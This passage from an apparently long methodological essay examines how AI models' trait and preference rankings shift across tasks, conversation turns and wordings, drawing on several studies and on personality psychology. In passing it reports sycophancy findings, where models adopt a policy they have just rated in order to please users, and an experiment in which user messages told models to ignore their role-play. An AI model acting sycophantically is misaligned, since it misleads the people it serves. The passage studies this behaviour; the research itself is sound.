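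AutoGen's results also suggest that the software around a model can affect its trait scores. Both agent systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, but the model's own conscientiousness score typically fell by only about 2 points when the place changed. A trait ranking from a plain chat interface may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's ranking inside an agent system.

### Five tasks and 1.2 million choices

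Trhlik and colleagues assigned no roles and changed only the task. They asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary), and with no stated task, which they call the neutral context. They named the task in one line before the options, then instructed the model in another line after them to carry it out and state its choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning in that context before it answered.

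The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were largely factual, about democracy and life expectancy. Each model compared every pair 20 times in both orders in each context, making 126,000 choices in total. In a second experiment, each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes, such as receiving $10,000 or a nuclear war.

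#### Task, wording and temperature

Trhlik and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the effect of changing the task with the effects of changing the wording and the temperature. Each cell in their analysis shows the effect of one change on one question, such as the "better vibes" question compared between the news article and the Reddit post.

| What changed | Cells with a significant difference | Average Spearman correlation between rankings |
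|---|---|---|
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) | 0.924 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.985 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.976 to 0.993 |

With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of cells will look significant even if nothing has changed. The temperature result is therefore what we would expect by chance. Changing the wording produced three significant cells, which is not clearly more than the one to two expected by chance. Changing the task produced 22, compared with three expected by chance. Across all five models, changing the task produced the same share of significant cells, 111 of 300.

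The correlations for wording (0.985) and task (0.924) are not quite comparable, because the first averages over all six questions, while the second appears to cover only the four matters of taste. On those four, the two wordings correlate at 0.980 on average. Changes in temperature can stand in for a plain rerun, since most of them hardly affected the rankings (the correlation was 0.992 or 0.993 at every setting above zero). Rewording lowers agreement a little below that level, and changing the task lowers it several times as much.

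The test behind the percentages compares wins within each pair of countries and then pools the pairs, so shifts in opposite directions can partly cancel. Trhlik and colleagues also tested each country's rank separately, with a correction that limits false positives. Changing the task altered 35.6% of cells in this test and changing the wording altered 8.9%, so wording has some effect on this model. They tried only one alternative wording, and another might have had a larger effect.

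#### Why a count of significant cells can mislead

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B without letting it reason. The swing in favour of richer or poorer countries shrank from 2 places between contexts to about 1.3, although the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41. The model kept the same choice more often when the two options swapped places (87.7% of the time, up from 81.6%), and with less noise, the test could detect smaller differences.

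The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant cells for countries, 33 of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B the smallest, 15 of 60. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context rises with capability. In the outcomes experiment, however, ranks moved by similar amounts on average, 2.7 places for Llama and 2.6 for Claude, while the share of significant changes was 12% for Llama and 33% for Claude. More of Llama's movement could have been noise. An auditor who counts significant changes could easily rate a model as more stable because its answers are noisier.

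A trait ranking would need many more trials to detect shifts of this size. Each country appeared in 560 comparisons for each question and context. Giving each of 144 traits 560 comparisons, with two traits per trial, would take 40,320 trials per context, or 201,600 for five contexts. That is about twice the total for all ten models in Krishna and colleagues' study.

### How a correlation of 0.96 hides local changes

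Across the five models, the rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one comparison.

Part of the explanation is how the 60.8% was counted. Five contexts give ten pairs to compare, and an outcome was counted if it changed significantly between any one pair. When each outcome is counted separately for each pair, 21.9% of the changes were significant.

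The rest comes from the Spearman formula, which gives most weight to large changes in rank. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four places. The outcomes ranged from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war, and a model doesn't need a stable character to rank those two far apart. Such obvious differences keep the overall correlation high while similar outcomes change places.

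Fourteen of the outcomes concerned human life. Each was either one death prevented or one healthy year of life added, in one of seven regions of the world. Suppose that these occupied 14 neighbouring places and that a new context reversed their order completely. The sum of squared shifts would be

14 × (14² − 1) / 3 = 910

and the correlation over all 50 outcomes would be

ρ = 1 − 6 × 910 / (50 × (50² − 1)) ≈ 0.96

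A model could therefore completely reverse its ranking of lives from different regions and still produce the published correlation. The actual changes were smaller, but some were considerable. Within the human-life outcomes, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was 0.42 for Qwen.

The effect is stronger with 144 traits. Reversing the order of 20 neighbouring traits leaves the overall correlation at 0.995. Krishna and colleagues argue that a model's personality lies in the traits ranked 51st to 100th. Even if a new context reversed the order of those 50 traits, the correlation would still be 0.92. A tester should therefore also compute agreement within smaller groups of traits, such as those for tone or habits of thought.

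Correlations within small groups call for caution. Trhlik and colleagues count self-preservation among the least stable domains, but it contains only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent outcomes is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

#### Order and distance

The distances between scores changed more than their order did. Trhlik and colleagues fixed the score of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's score by another's, which gives a kind of exchange rate. For the typical pair, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap comes from comparing the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates, and some seems to depend on reasoning, since Qwen's typical ratio of largest to smallest was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without it.

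Some changes in order would matter to an auditor regardless of their size. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions while writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

### The neutral prompt is also a context

A neutral prompt, which states no task, still affects how models answer. Given this prompt, the models wrote in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context. On matters of taste, every model also ranked countries of the Global North higher in the neutral context than in its own average over the five contexts, and lower than that average in the vlog script. Earlier work had found that models favour the Global North, and a study that used only the neutral prompt would have overstated this tendency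 for all five models.

In the outcome rankings, the neutral context was the second most unusual of the five, after the Reddit post. Those two differed most from each other, by 3.5 places on average, compared with 1.9 between the school essay and the vlog script. A tester who treats the ranking from the neutral prompt as the model's true ranking and measures the others against it will therefore overestimate how much the model varies between ordinary tasks.

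The trait-choice template also supplies context. It sets up a conversation with a person, and the first message adds a topic, a language and often a task. Maiya and colleagues therefore measured how models choose when they answer a stranger's first message in a chat. This is a reasonable baseline for a chatbot, but a code review is a better one for a model that mostly reviews code. A tester who uses several contexts can also compare the results from each with the average across all of them, which avoids treating any single context as the standard.

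### From countries and outcomes to traits

The models Trhlik and colleagues tested chose between countries and between outcomes, not between traits of their own. Trait choices could be more stable than those choices, because character training aims at how an assistant behaves and probably has less effect on which country it picks as cooler. They could also be less stable, because some traits don't fit some tasks. A model writing a news article can favour Peru as easily as Japan, but it can hardly be *sarcastic* and still produce a news article.

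It is also unclear whose preferences the models expressed. The vlog script has the model write as the person on camera, and a Reddit post has an author too. A model could have stable preferences and still write what it expects a vlogger to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects. The tasks also differ in several ways at once, including formality, audience and whether the text is in the first person, so we can't tell from the results which of these mattered.

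Trhlik and colleagues' closest evidence on traits comes from an exploratory experiment in which nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the same five contexts. They scored the texts for six emotions and the Big Five personality traits, then ranked the models on each emotion or trait in every context. The rankings agreed only moderately across contexts, with an average Kendall's W of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. But the median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, so very small shifts could reorder them. The experiment also compares models on one trait at a time, whereas a trait ranking compares traits within one model.

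### After the first reply

Maiya and colleagues tested a model partway through a conversation, though the experiment didn't involve trait choices. The original, untrained model answered a user's request. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained version of the same model wrote the second reply. The trained model had to continue a conversation in which the assistant hadn't yet shown any of its new character.

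They compared two stages of training. Distillation trains the model on replies that the teacher model wrote in character. Full character training adds introspection, which trains the model on 10,000 of its own reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. A classifier then predicted which of 11 personas each second reply expressed. The F1 score combines how many of a persona's replies the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that persona. A perfect score is 1.

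| Model | After distillation alone | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Distilled models more often returned to the manner of the standard assistant. The scores cover only second replies, so they don't show how much of the difference the earlier turn caused. The classifier's task was also easier than the trait judge's, because personas such as *sarcastic*, *poetic* and *remorseful* are pronounced, and a classifier can still recognize one after it has become much milder. The result supports introspection as a training method, but it can't show that the order of 144 traits would be the same at the second turn.

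In another of their experiments, they added instructions to users' messages, such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. When the persona came only from a system prompt, the models often returned to the ordinary assistant style. This is a concern for the trait-choice test, which also relies on a system prompt to get the model to adopt a trait. Few users would tell a model to drop its role, but a long conversation might also weaken the system prompt's instruction.

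### Characters over eighteen turns

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured how well models maintain characters they are told to play. They told seven models to play people with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and included a default condition with no character. Each model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also scored all the models' writing, including their own, on the same scale from 0 to 36, without seeing the instructions. On a sample of 20 texts, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists (intraclass correlation 0.95).

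The characters were very consistent between separate conversations. With 50 repeats per condition, differences between repeats accounted for about 7% of the variance in both self-reports and ratings. That share is small partly because the characters were so different, with average self-reports ranging from 1.2 to 29. Traits that a model chooses for itself would be closer together, so the same amount of noise would make up a larger share of the variance.

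The default condition is more relevant to an assistant's own character, and there the models differed widely in how consistent their self-reports were. Over repeated conversations, the standard deviation was 0.88 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Self-reports in this condition averaged 14.7, while the raters gave the writing only 2.2.

In a second experiment, each model talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The models filled in the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18, and the raters scored the conversation up to each of those points.

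| Character | Change in self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Change in raters' score, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate signs | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Few signs | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Default | Not given as a single figure | +0.40 |

The models kept describing themselves as the same character but showed less of it as the conversations went on. For the character with strong signs, scores fell most in GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and least in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). The character may have faded more in the later turns than these numbers suggest, because each score covers everything the model had written so far. If a score were a simple average over turns, a drop of 3.5 points by turn 18 would mean that turns 7 to 18 were about 5 points lower than the first six. The raters also agreed less as the conversations grew longer (from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18), so the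 later scores are less precise.

The default assistant changed little, which is reassuring, but its conversation partner did nothing to provoke a change. *The Assistant Axis* found that models drifted further in therapy-like conversations. The trait adopted in the trait-choice test is more like an instructed character than a default one, so it could fade in the same way.

Fading can look like a change of preference. Suppose that a model chooses *poetic* over *methodical* 80% of the time, and that the judge labels its ordinary style *poetic* only 10% of the time. If half of its replies at turn 12 have slipped back into the ordinary style, *poetic* will win

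0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

of the trials. Its lead over *methodical* of 241 Elo points has become a deficit of 35, although the model made the same choice at the start. Repeating the detection check with assigned traits at each turn would separate the two explanations. The judge should read each reply on its own, because the full conversation would let it identify the trait from the first answer.

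## Telling noise from situational character

Suppose that *gentle* ranks 10th among a model's traits when users are upset and 90th when they want a contract checked. A tester could conclude that the test is unreliable or that the model is gentle with upset users. To decide, the tester needs to know whether the difference repeats and what the ranking was supposed to describe. The difference is a source of error if the ranking was published as the model's general character, but it is useful evidence for someone who wants to know how the model treats upset users.

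Psychologists argued about the same problem in people for much of the twentieth century, and some of their methods work for models too.

### The argument about people

In the traditional view, a trait is a tendency that shows up nearly everywhere, so a conscientious person is conscientious at work, at home and in traffic. Walter Mischel challenged this view in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. To test it, researchers rank a group of people by friendliness in one situation, rank them again in another, and correlate the two rankings. If friendliness is a broad trait, the friendliest child in the dining hall should also be among the friendliest in the playground. These correlations had been disappointingly low since the 1920s. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites Mischel's book for the related claim that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely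 exceeds about 0.20.

Some psychologists took such findings as evidence against the idea of personality. But Mischel went on to build a theory of personality, the main subject of his retrospective, *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*.

Defenders of broad traits replied that behaviour in a single situation is too noisy and that researchers should average over many situations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.20, averages over two separate sets of 20 situations correlate at 0.83.

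Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accepted the arithmetic of averaging but argued that it discards part of the personality. They compared averaging to studying only the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it doesn't explain why the weather changes from day to day. They proposed describing people by if-then profiles as well as by averages. For example, a child becomes aggressive if an adult scolds them, but the aggression disappears if another child is friendly.

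Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe individual campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They chose five situations from these: another child teasing or provoking the child, another child making a friendly approach, and an adult praising the child, giving a warning, or imposing a time-out. For each situation, they expressed a child's behaviour relative to the group's norm. This removed the shifts that everyone shared, such as children generally being more aggressive when teased.

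If only noise had remained, a child's profile in one sample of occasions would not have resembled the profile in another. Mischel and Shoda illustrate the results with the verbal aggression of two children. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the group after an adult's warning but below average when another child was friendly. The correlation between the two samples was 0.89 for Child 9's profile and 0.49 for Child 28's. Because each profile has only five points, two unrelated profiles would correlate by chance at 0.49 or more about one time in five, and at 0.89 or more about one time in forty. The case for if-then profiles therefore depends on many children showing some stability, rather than on any single child.

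Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, tried to keep both the average and the variation. They describe a trait as a distribution of states, which records how often a person behaves at each level of the trait. An extravert's distribution is centred higher, but an extravert still sometimes behaves quietly. They also include in the trait the mechanisms that explain why people react differently to situations.

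Unlike an if-then profile, a distribution does not record which situations bring out a trait. One model could be gentle with children and blunt with experts, and another could be the reverse. Their distributions for *gentle* might be identical, even though the difference would matter to a parent.

### What carries over to language models

The human correlations measure rank-order stability, which compares different people on one trait, not different traits within one person. The 0.20 for people is therefore no basis for judging whether a rank correlation of 0.90 between one model's contexts is high.

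The tester can give a model exactly the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier runs, and so measure the noise directly. This is a large advantage over the camp's observers, who had to wait for someone to tease Child 9.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Children at a camp have separate histories, but language models are few and closely related, since they learn from overlapping text and sometimes start from the same weights. An average over ten models is therefore a less convincing norm than an average over a camp. A model will also play almost any character on request, so it is less clear than with a child that the same individual is answering in every context.

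People and models may also differ in how much a question's wording affects their answers. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people answered variants of a personality scale consistently and models didn't, and concluded that human personality is stable across contexts while that of models is not. But rewording a question doesn't change the context. The camp's children might have answered two versions of a questionnaire identically and still behaved differently with adults than with each other. Jung and colleagues' comparison also showed that the gap between people and models isn't always so wide.

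In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply Whole Trait Theory to language models. They instructed agents to be high or low on one Big Five trait and put them into four conversations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone. They favour interpreting the variation across conversations as human-like adaptation rather than inconsistency.

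How much the agents varied between settings depended on the measure. Agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, and those told to be disagreeable scored 4.6 or 4.7, so context made almost no difference on this measure. When a language model that knew the task rated the agents' personalities, the differences were weaker in the dispute and the comforting conversation. They were weaker in the dispute and the artwork decision when the rater was a classifier that saw only the text. Some of the apparent adaptation may therefore come from the rater. If a trait looks weaker in one setting, that could be adaptation or noise, unless the same weakening recurs in a second set of conversations.

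### Splitting the variation in scores

The camp study removed shared shifts and then checked whether the rest repeated. A tester can go further and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. It treats each trait's score as a sum:

score = average + trait + trait-by-context + trait-by-wording + residual

The trait part is how far a trait scores above or below the others overall. The trait-by-context part is how much the trait rises or falls in a particular context, and the trait-by-wording part is how much it rises or falls with a particular wording of the instruction. The residual is everything else: sampling, inconsistency in the judge's choices, which pairs and messages were drawn, and any effect that appears only with one wording in one context. The formula needs no separate terms for context and wording because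 Elo scores have a fixed average, so neither can raise all the traits at once.

In an invented example, the variances are 60 for general differences between traits, 20 for shifts between contexts, 5 for shifts between wordings and 15 for noise. They add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total variance. If the noise has the same standard deviation as in the 24-trait design with 2,760 trials, about 23 Elo points, then the standard deviation is 46 points for general differences between traits, 27 for shifts between contexts and 13 for shifts between wordings.

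Call one complete run of the test, in one context and with one wording, a trial set. Its reliability as a measure of the model's general ranking is

60 / (60 + 20 + 5 + 15) = 0.60

Repeating the same trial set fifteen times would raise this only to 60 / (60 + 20 + 5 + 1) = 0.70, because the repeats all share one context and one wording. Spreading the fifteen over five contexts, with the same three wordings in each, does much better:

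reliability = V(trait) / (V(trait) + V(trait-by-context) / contexts + V(trait-by-wording) / wordings + V(residual) / (contexts × wordings))

60 / (60 + 20/5 + 5/3 + 15/15) = 0.90

#### Estimating the parts

The simplest way to estimate the four parts is to correlate pairs of trial sets. If the residual is pure noise, the example gives these expected values:

| Two trial sets with | Variance in common | Expected correlation |
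|---|---|---|
| The same context and wording | 60 + 20 + 5 | 0.85 |
| The same context, different wordings | 60 + 20 | 0.80 |
| Different contexts, the same wording | 60 + 5 | 0.65 |
| Different contexts and wordings | 60 | 0.60 |

The share due to context is 0.20 (0.85 minus 0.65), and the share due to wording is 0.05 (0.85 minus 0.80). The same subtraction, applied very roughly to Trhlik and colleagues' rankings of countries, gives about 7% of the variance for the task and 1% for the wording. There are no comparable figures for traits.

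An analysis of variance uses the whole grid at once. It produces a mean square, M, for each part, and the tester converts these into variances:

V(residual) = M(residual)

V(trait-by-context) = (M(trait-by-context) − M(residual)) / wordings

V(trait-by-wording) = (M(trait-by-wording) − M(residual)) / contexts

V(trait) = (M(trait) − M(trait-by-context) − M(trait-by-wording) + M(residual)) / (contexts × wordings)

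In the example, the expected mean squares are 1,000 for traits, 75 for trait-by-context, 40 for trait-by-wording and 15 for the residual, which convert back to variance components of 60, 20, 5 and 15. An estimate from real data can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero, and researchers usually report it as zero. Running each trial set twice would show how much of the residual is noise and how much is a repeatable effect of one wording in one context.

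#### The same numbers, other questions

The 0.90 applies only to the general ranking. For the ranking in one context, the 20 counts as signal instead of error. One trial set then has a reliability of (60 + 20) / 100 = 0.80, and three wordings in that context give 80 / (80 + 5/3 + 15/3) = 0.92. So a single trial set can be a fairly good measure of how a model behaves with upset users but a mediocre measure of its general character.

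| What the tester wants to know | Five contexts, one wording | Five contexts, three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The general ranking, over all contexts of this kind | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| The average ranking over exactly these five contexts | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| The ranking within one of the contexts | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| The shifts between contexts | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The shifts between contexts are the hardest to measure because their variance is only 20, while the noise in each context is 15 with one wording or 5 with three. Using the same wordings in every context helps, because a wording's effect on a trait then cancels when the tester subtracts one context's result from another's.

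#### What the calculation assumes

The value of 0.90 is calculated as if the five contexts were a random sample of all the contexts that matter. Testers rarely sample at random and instead choose a few contexts that come to mind. Results from five ordinary office tasks are a poor guide to results from a conversation with someone in distress. Measuring more traits doesn't help, because even with 144 traits the sample still has only five contexts.

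The method also assumes that contexts are about equally unusual. If four of them give nearly the same ranking and a therapy-like conversation gives a very different one, the average of 20 describes none of them. A table of correlations between every pair of contexts would show this.

Differences in scale between contexts can look like changes of character. Suppose the judge has more trouble recognizing traits in technical replies, so every score there is half as far from the average. A trait at +100 elsewhere drops to +50, and one at −100 rises to −50. The calculation counts this as trait-by-context variation, although the order of the traits hasn't changed. Rescaling the scores to the same spread in each context removes the problem, but hides any context in which the model's preferences are actually weaker. Reporting the results with and without rescaling avoids having to guess why the spread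 differs.

Finally, the residuals have to be independent. If every context uses the same randomly drawn pairs, the calculation will include chance effects from that draw in the general ranking. Fitting all the scores together corrects for most of these effects, and a second run with newly drawn pairs shows how much remains.

### Tests for a situational profile

A large trait-by-context variance shows that, on average, context affects which traits this model favors. A more specific claim, such as that the model becomes gentler with upset users, requires a situational profile, which lists how far each trait in each context is above or below that trait's average across contexts. A profile should pass four tests before anyone treats it as part of a model's character.

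Shifts that reflect situational character should repeat on a rerun. The tester runs the whole grid again with new pairs and messages, then correlates the two sets of shifts. The correlation should be close to the reliability in the last row of the table, which is 0.57 with one wording and 0.80 with three. With 24 traits in five contexts, there are 120 shifts to compare, so luck is much less of a concern than with the five points per child at the camp. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the model behaves the same way everywhere, because real shifts may be too small to detect with the number of trials used.

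A real situational shift in a model's trait ranking should survive rewording, but a simple comparison can easily overstate how well it does. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered forced-choice questions while playing people with particular attributes, such as a high tolerance for risk. For each attribute they estimated a gain, the factor by which training strengthened or weakened its effect on the answers. The gains under one wording correlated with those under another at 0.97 to 0.99, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 after the researchers removed the average that all the gains shared. Correlating whole trait rankings can mislead a tester in the same way, since the general order of the traits will dominate the result, so the comparison should include only the shifts from that order.

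It should predict choices on new messages in the same context. The tester sets some messages aside, then predicts the model's choices on them from the general ranking alone and from the general ranking plus the shifts. Measured shifts exaggerate the true ones, because the largest are partly luck, so they need shrinking first:

best estimate of a shift = measured shift × V(trait-by-context) / (V(trait-by-context) + V(residual) / wordings)

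A measured rise of 50 points shrinks to 29 if the test used one wording and to 40 if it used three. Even real shifts improve single predictions only a little. If two traits are tied in the general ranking, a typical difference in their shifts raises the chance that the model chooses one over the other from 50% to about 55%. The tester therefore needs thousands of held-out trials, and should compare the probabilities the two methods assigned to the actual choices instead of counting correct guesses.

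Zhou and colleagues' results show that a pattern can predict answers to new questions and still be specific to one wording, which is why this test can't replace the rewording test. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and predicted answers to 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, separate gains for each attribute and type of question predicted better than a single gain for everything, and the improvement persisted when they reversed the answer order or used an independently written set of questions. But when they changed the wording of the prompt, newly fitted gains predicted better than the old ones in all six models, even after they rescaled the old ones. Changing the context mattered less in their data. In five models, gains for 16 psychological attributes often remained useful across five country settings.

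Finally, situational character should differ between models. Suppose that *gentle* rises by 120 points with upset users on average across ten models, and by 135 in the model under test. Almost all of that rise probably reflects the situation, and only 15 points are particular to this model. Now suppose that *blunt* falls by 80 points on average but only by 20 in this model. That fall is 60 points smaller than average, which is worth reporting even though *blunt* fell. Subtracting the average of the models in each context isolates these differences, just as comparing each child with the whole camp does.

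A shift that all the models share is weak evidence about any one model's character, but the situation doesn't always require it. All ten developers may have trained their assistants to comfort people, in which case the shift reflects a shared character. Assigning traits to the models and checking whether the judge and human readers can detect them, as in the check for topic effects, shows whether the situation allowed other traits to appear.

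### What could produce a profile

A profile that passes these tests is a real regularity in the model's choices. Researchers disagree about how to explain such regularities, and their explanations differ most in what they predict for untested contexts.

| Reading | What stays the same between contexts | Prediction for an untested context |
|---|---|---|
| A stable character that shows itself differently | One set of dispositions and ways of reacting | Follows from features it shares with tested contexts |
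| Context-bound stances | Nothing general, only separate habits | Uncertain, unless it closely resembles a tested one |
| Role-play | The ability to play many characters | Depends on which character the context brings up |
| Inference about the user's expectations | The tendency to give users what they seem to want | Depends on what users there seem to want |

#### A stable character

The best argument for a stable character is that the same weights produce every reply and developers train them towards one persona. Variation would then depend on the situation, as it does in a child who is aggressive only when scolded.

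Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the internal mechanism this would require. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and searched for features that were active for one reaction but not the other. These features still distinguished the reactions after thorough paraphrasing, although the difference shrank for neuroticism (from 274 of the 500 pairs to 151) and for openness (from 132 to 95).

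The researchers then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and weakening it lowered the share to 40%. Strengthening the openness feature raised the share of open choices only from 52% to 54%, and weakening it left the share at 52%.

This shows that one internal feature can influence choices in varied situations, which a stable character would need. But the scores are pooled over all the situations, so a feature could have had a strong effect in half of them and none in the rest. The experiment also set how active the feature was. A stable character would require the feature to behave predictably when nobody interferes with it, and to check this, the tester would have to record its natural activity in each context.

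#### Context-bound stances

A model learns from very different examples of coding help, emotional support and fiction, and training doesn't guarantee that it will learn a single character. If it learns several, averaging its trait rankings over contexts is like averaging several people's personalities.

Wei and colleagues found that, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, different questions on one topic produced similar activity in personality-related neurons, and that the activity for four topics formed separate clusters. This fits the idea that a model has a stance for each topic. However, their method for drawing the clusters picks out whatever best separates the labelled topics, which may again be subject matter rather than personality.

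Stronger evidence comes from behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared how 11 models behaved on the same tasks with and without a related questionnaire earlier in the conversation:

| Behaviour | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| Implicit bias | +0.98 |
| Honesty about confidence | +0.45 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.41 |
| Sycophancy | −0.02 |

One model can thus be very stable in one respect and not at all stable in another, which makes it hard to give a single answer about whether models have a character. This is also a reason to report the trait-by-context share separately for each trait, because an average over 144 traits could hide the same kind of contrast.

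The average correlation for sycophancy, −0.02, looks like noise but hides strong negative correlations in several models. Qwen 235B had a correlation of −0.96, Gemini 2.5 Flash −0.90 and DeepSeek V3.1 −0.89. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, not −1, so these models' behaviour seems to have changed systematically when the questionnaire was present. Some of the reversal could come from the scoring, though, because the experiment paired opposite policies.

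#### Role-play

Many researchers think of a language model as a simulator of characters, and of the assistant as the character it plays by default. In this view, the preferences we observe belong to whichever character is active. A context that elicits a different character will produce a different ranking, and asking which ranking is the model's own may be a mistake.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how much these characters have in common inside the model. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which one to complete. They used these choices to score each task, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from the model's internal activity. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the actual scores of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the new tasks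 came from a topic left out of training.

They then instructed the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). Although the probe was trained only on the assistant, its predictions of the evil character's choices correlated at +0.24 with the actual choices. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task, and subtracting it on the other, changed how often six characters chose the boosted task from about 5% to about 95%.

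The characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanism for rating options but rate different options highly. This weakens the stable-character reading, because characters can share a representation of preference without having the same preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent behind all the characters. They found that the probes' errors leaned towards the character the probes were trained on, and no more towards the assistant than towards several other characters.

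Maiya and colleagues' character-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for all eleven characters, using the best-performing layer of the network for each. But the sharing didn't extend to a much larger Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues trained to be sadistic. A probe from the ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadistic model's choices (−0.10), and a probe from the sadistic model did no better on the assistant's (+0.05). It may be that training builds a new set of preferences, while an instruction only rearranges the old one. Steering along the probe's direction also didn't work on the larger model.

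The trait-choice template tells the model to adopt a trait, so on the role-play reading the model must pick a role before it plays one, and presumably the default assistant does the picking. That default looks fairly steady. When Gilg and colleagues added the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the scores correlated at 0.975 with those obtained without it. On open-weight models, a tester can check whether a context replaces the assistant before the choice by measuring how far the context moves the model from its usual persona, as *The Assistant Axis* does.

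#### What the user seems to expect

Developers train assistants partly on what people like, so a model that predicts and supplies what each user wants will be gentle with upset users and precise with accountants, even if it has no character beyond a tendency to please. The test's template may encourage this behavior, because it includes an instruction not to confuse the conversational partner.

The sycophancy results in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* are the best evidence for this reading. Models that had just rated a policy, such as agreeing with others, tended to adopt it without being asked. This would explain why the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 in separate sessions. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so guessing at expectations doesn't explain everything. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama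 3.3 70B, kept a clear correlation overall.

A direct test would keep each context the same and change only the stated expectation. The tester runs each context first as a baseline, then with a sentence in which the user says any manner of reply is fine, and then with a request for an unusual manner. If the second version reduces the trait-by-context variance from 20 to 5, most of the profile came from guessing what users wanted. The third version shows how readily the model follows a stated request, which helps in judging whether the permissive sentence was strong enough to have an effect. The baseline needs an extra sentence of the same length, for the reason given earlier for descriptions of the user.

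#### When the choice of reading matters

An auditor who only wants to know how a model behaves in five tested contexts does not need to choose between these readings, because a profile that passes the tests is equally useful under all of them. The choice matters for extending the result to a sixth context. With the invented variances, the average over five contexts and three wordings would correlate at about 0.82 with the true ranking in a new context of the same kind. A tester can check this by leaving out each context in turn and predicting its ranking from the others.

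Mischel and Shoda's approach to situations could improve the prediction. They classified situations by what happened between people, such as a warning from an adult, instead of by place, such as the dining hall. "A frustrated user" may be a better unit than "coding" or "cookery", because frustrated users turn up in both. If rankings for frustrated users are more alike across topics than rankings for one topic are across moods, user frustration can help predict rankings in new contexts. That would favour the stable-character reading over separate stances, although a model that guesses what frustrated users want could produce the same pattern.

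## Deciding whether a difference between two rankings is real

An auditor comparing two models, or one model before and after training, has two lists of 144 scores. The lists would differ even if the models behaved identically, so the auditor first needs to know how large a difference noise alone could produce.

### The smallest detectable change

Doctors face the same problem with questionnaires that patients fill in before and after treatment. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, define the smallest detectable change as the smallest one that falls outside measurement error:

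smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error

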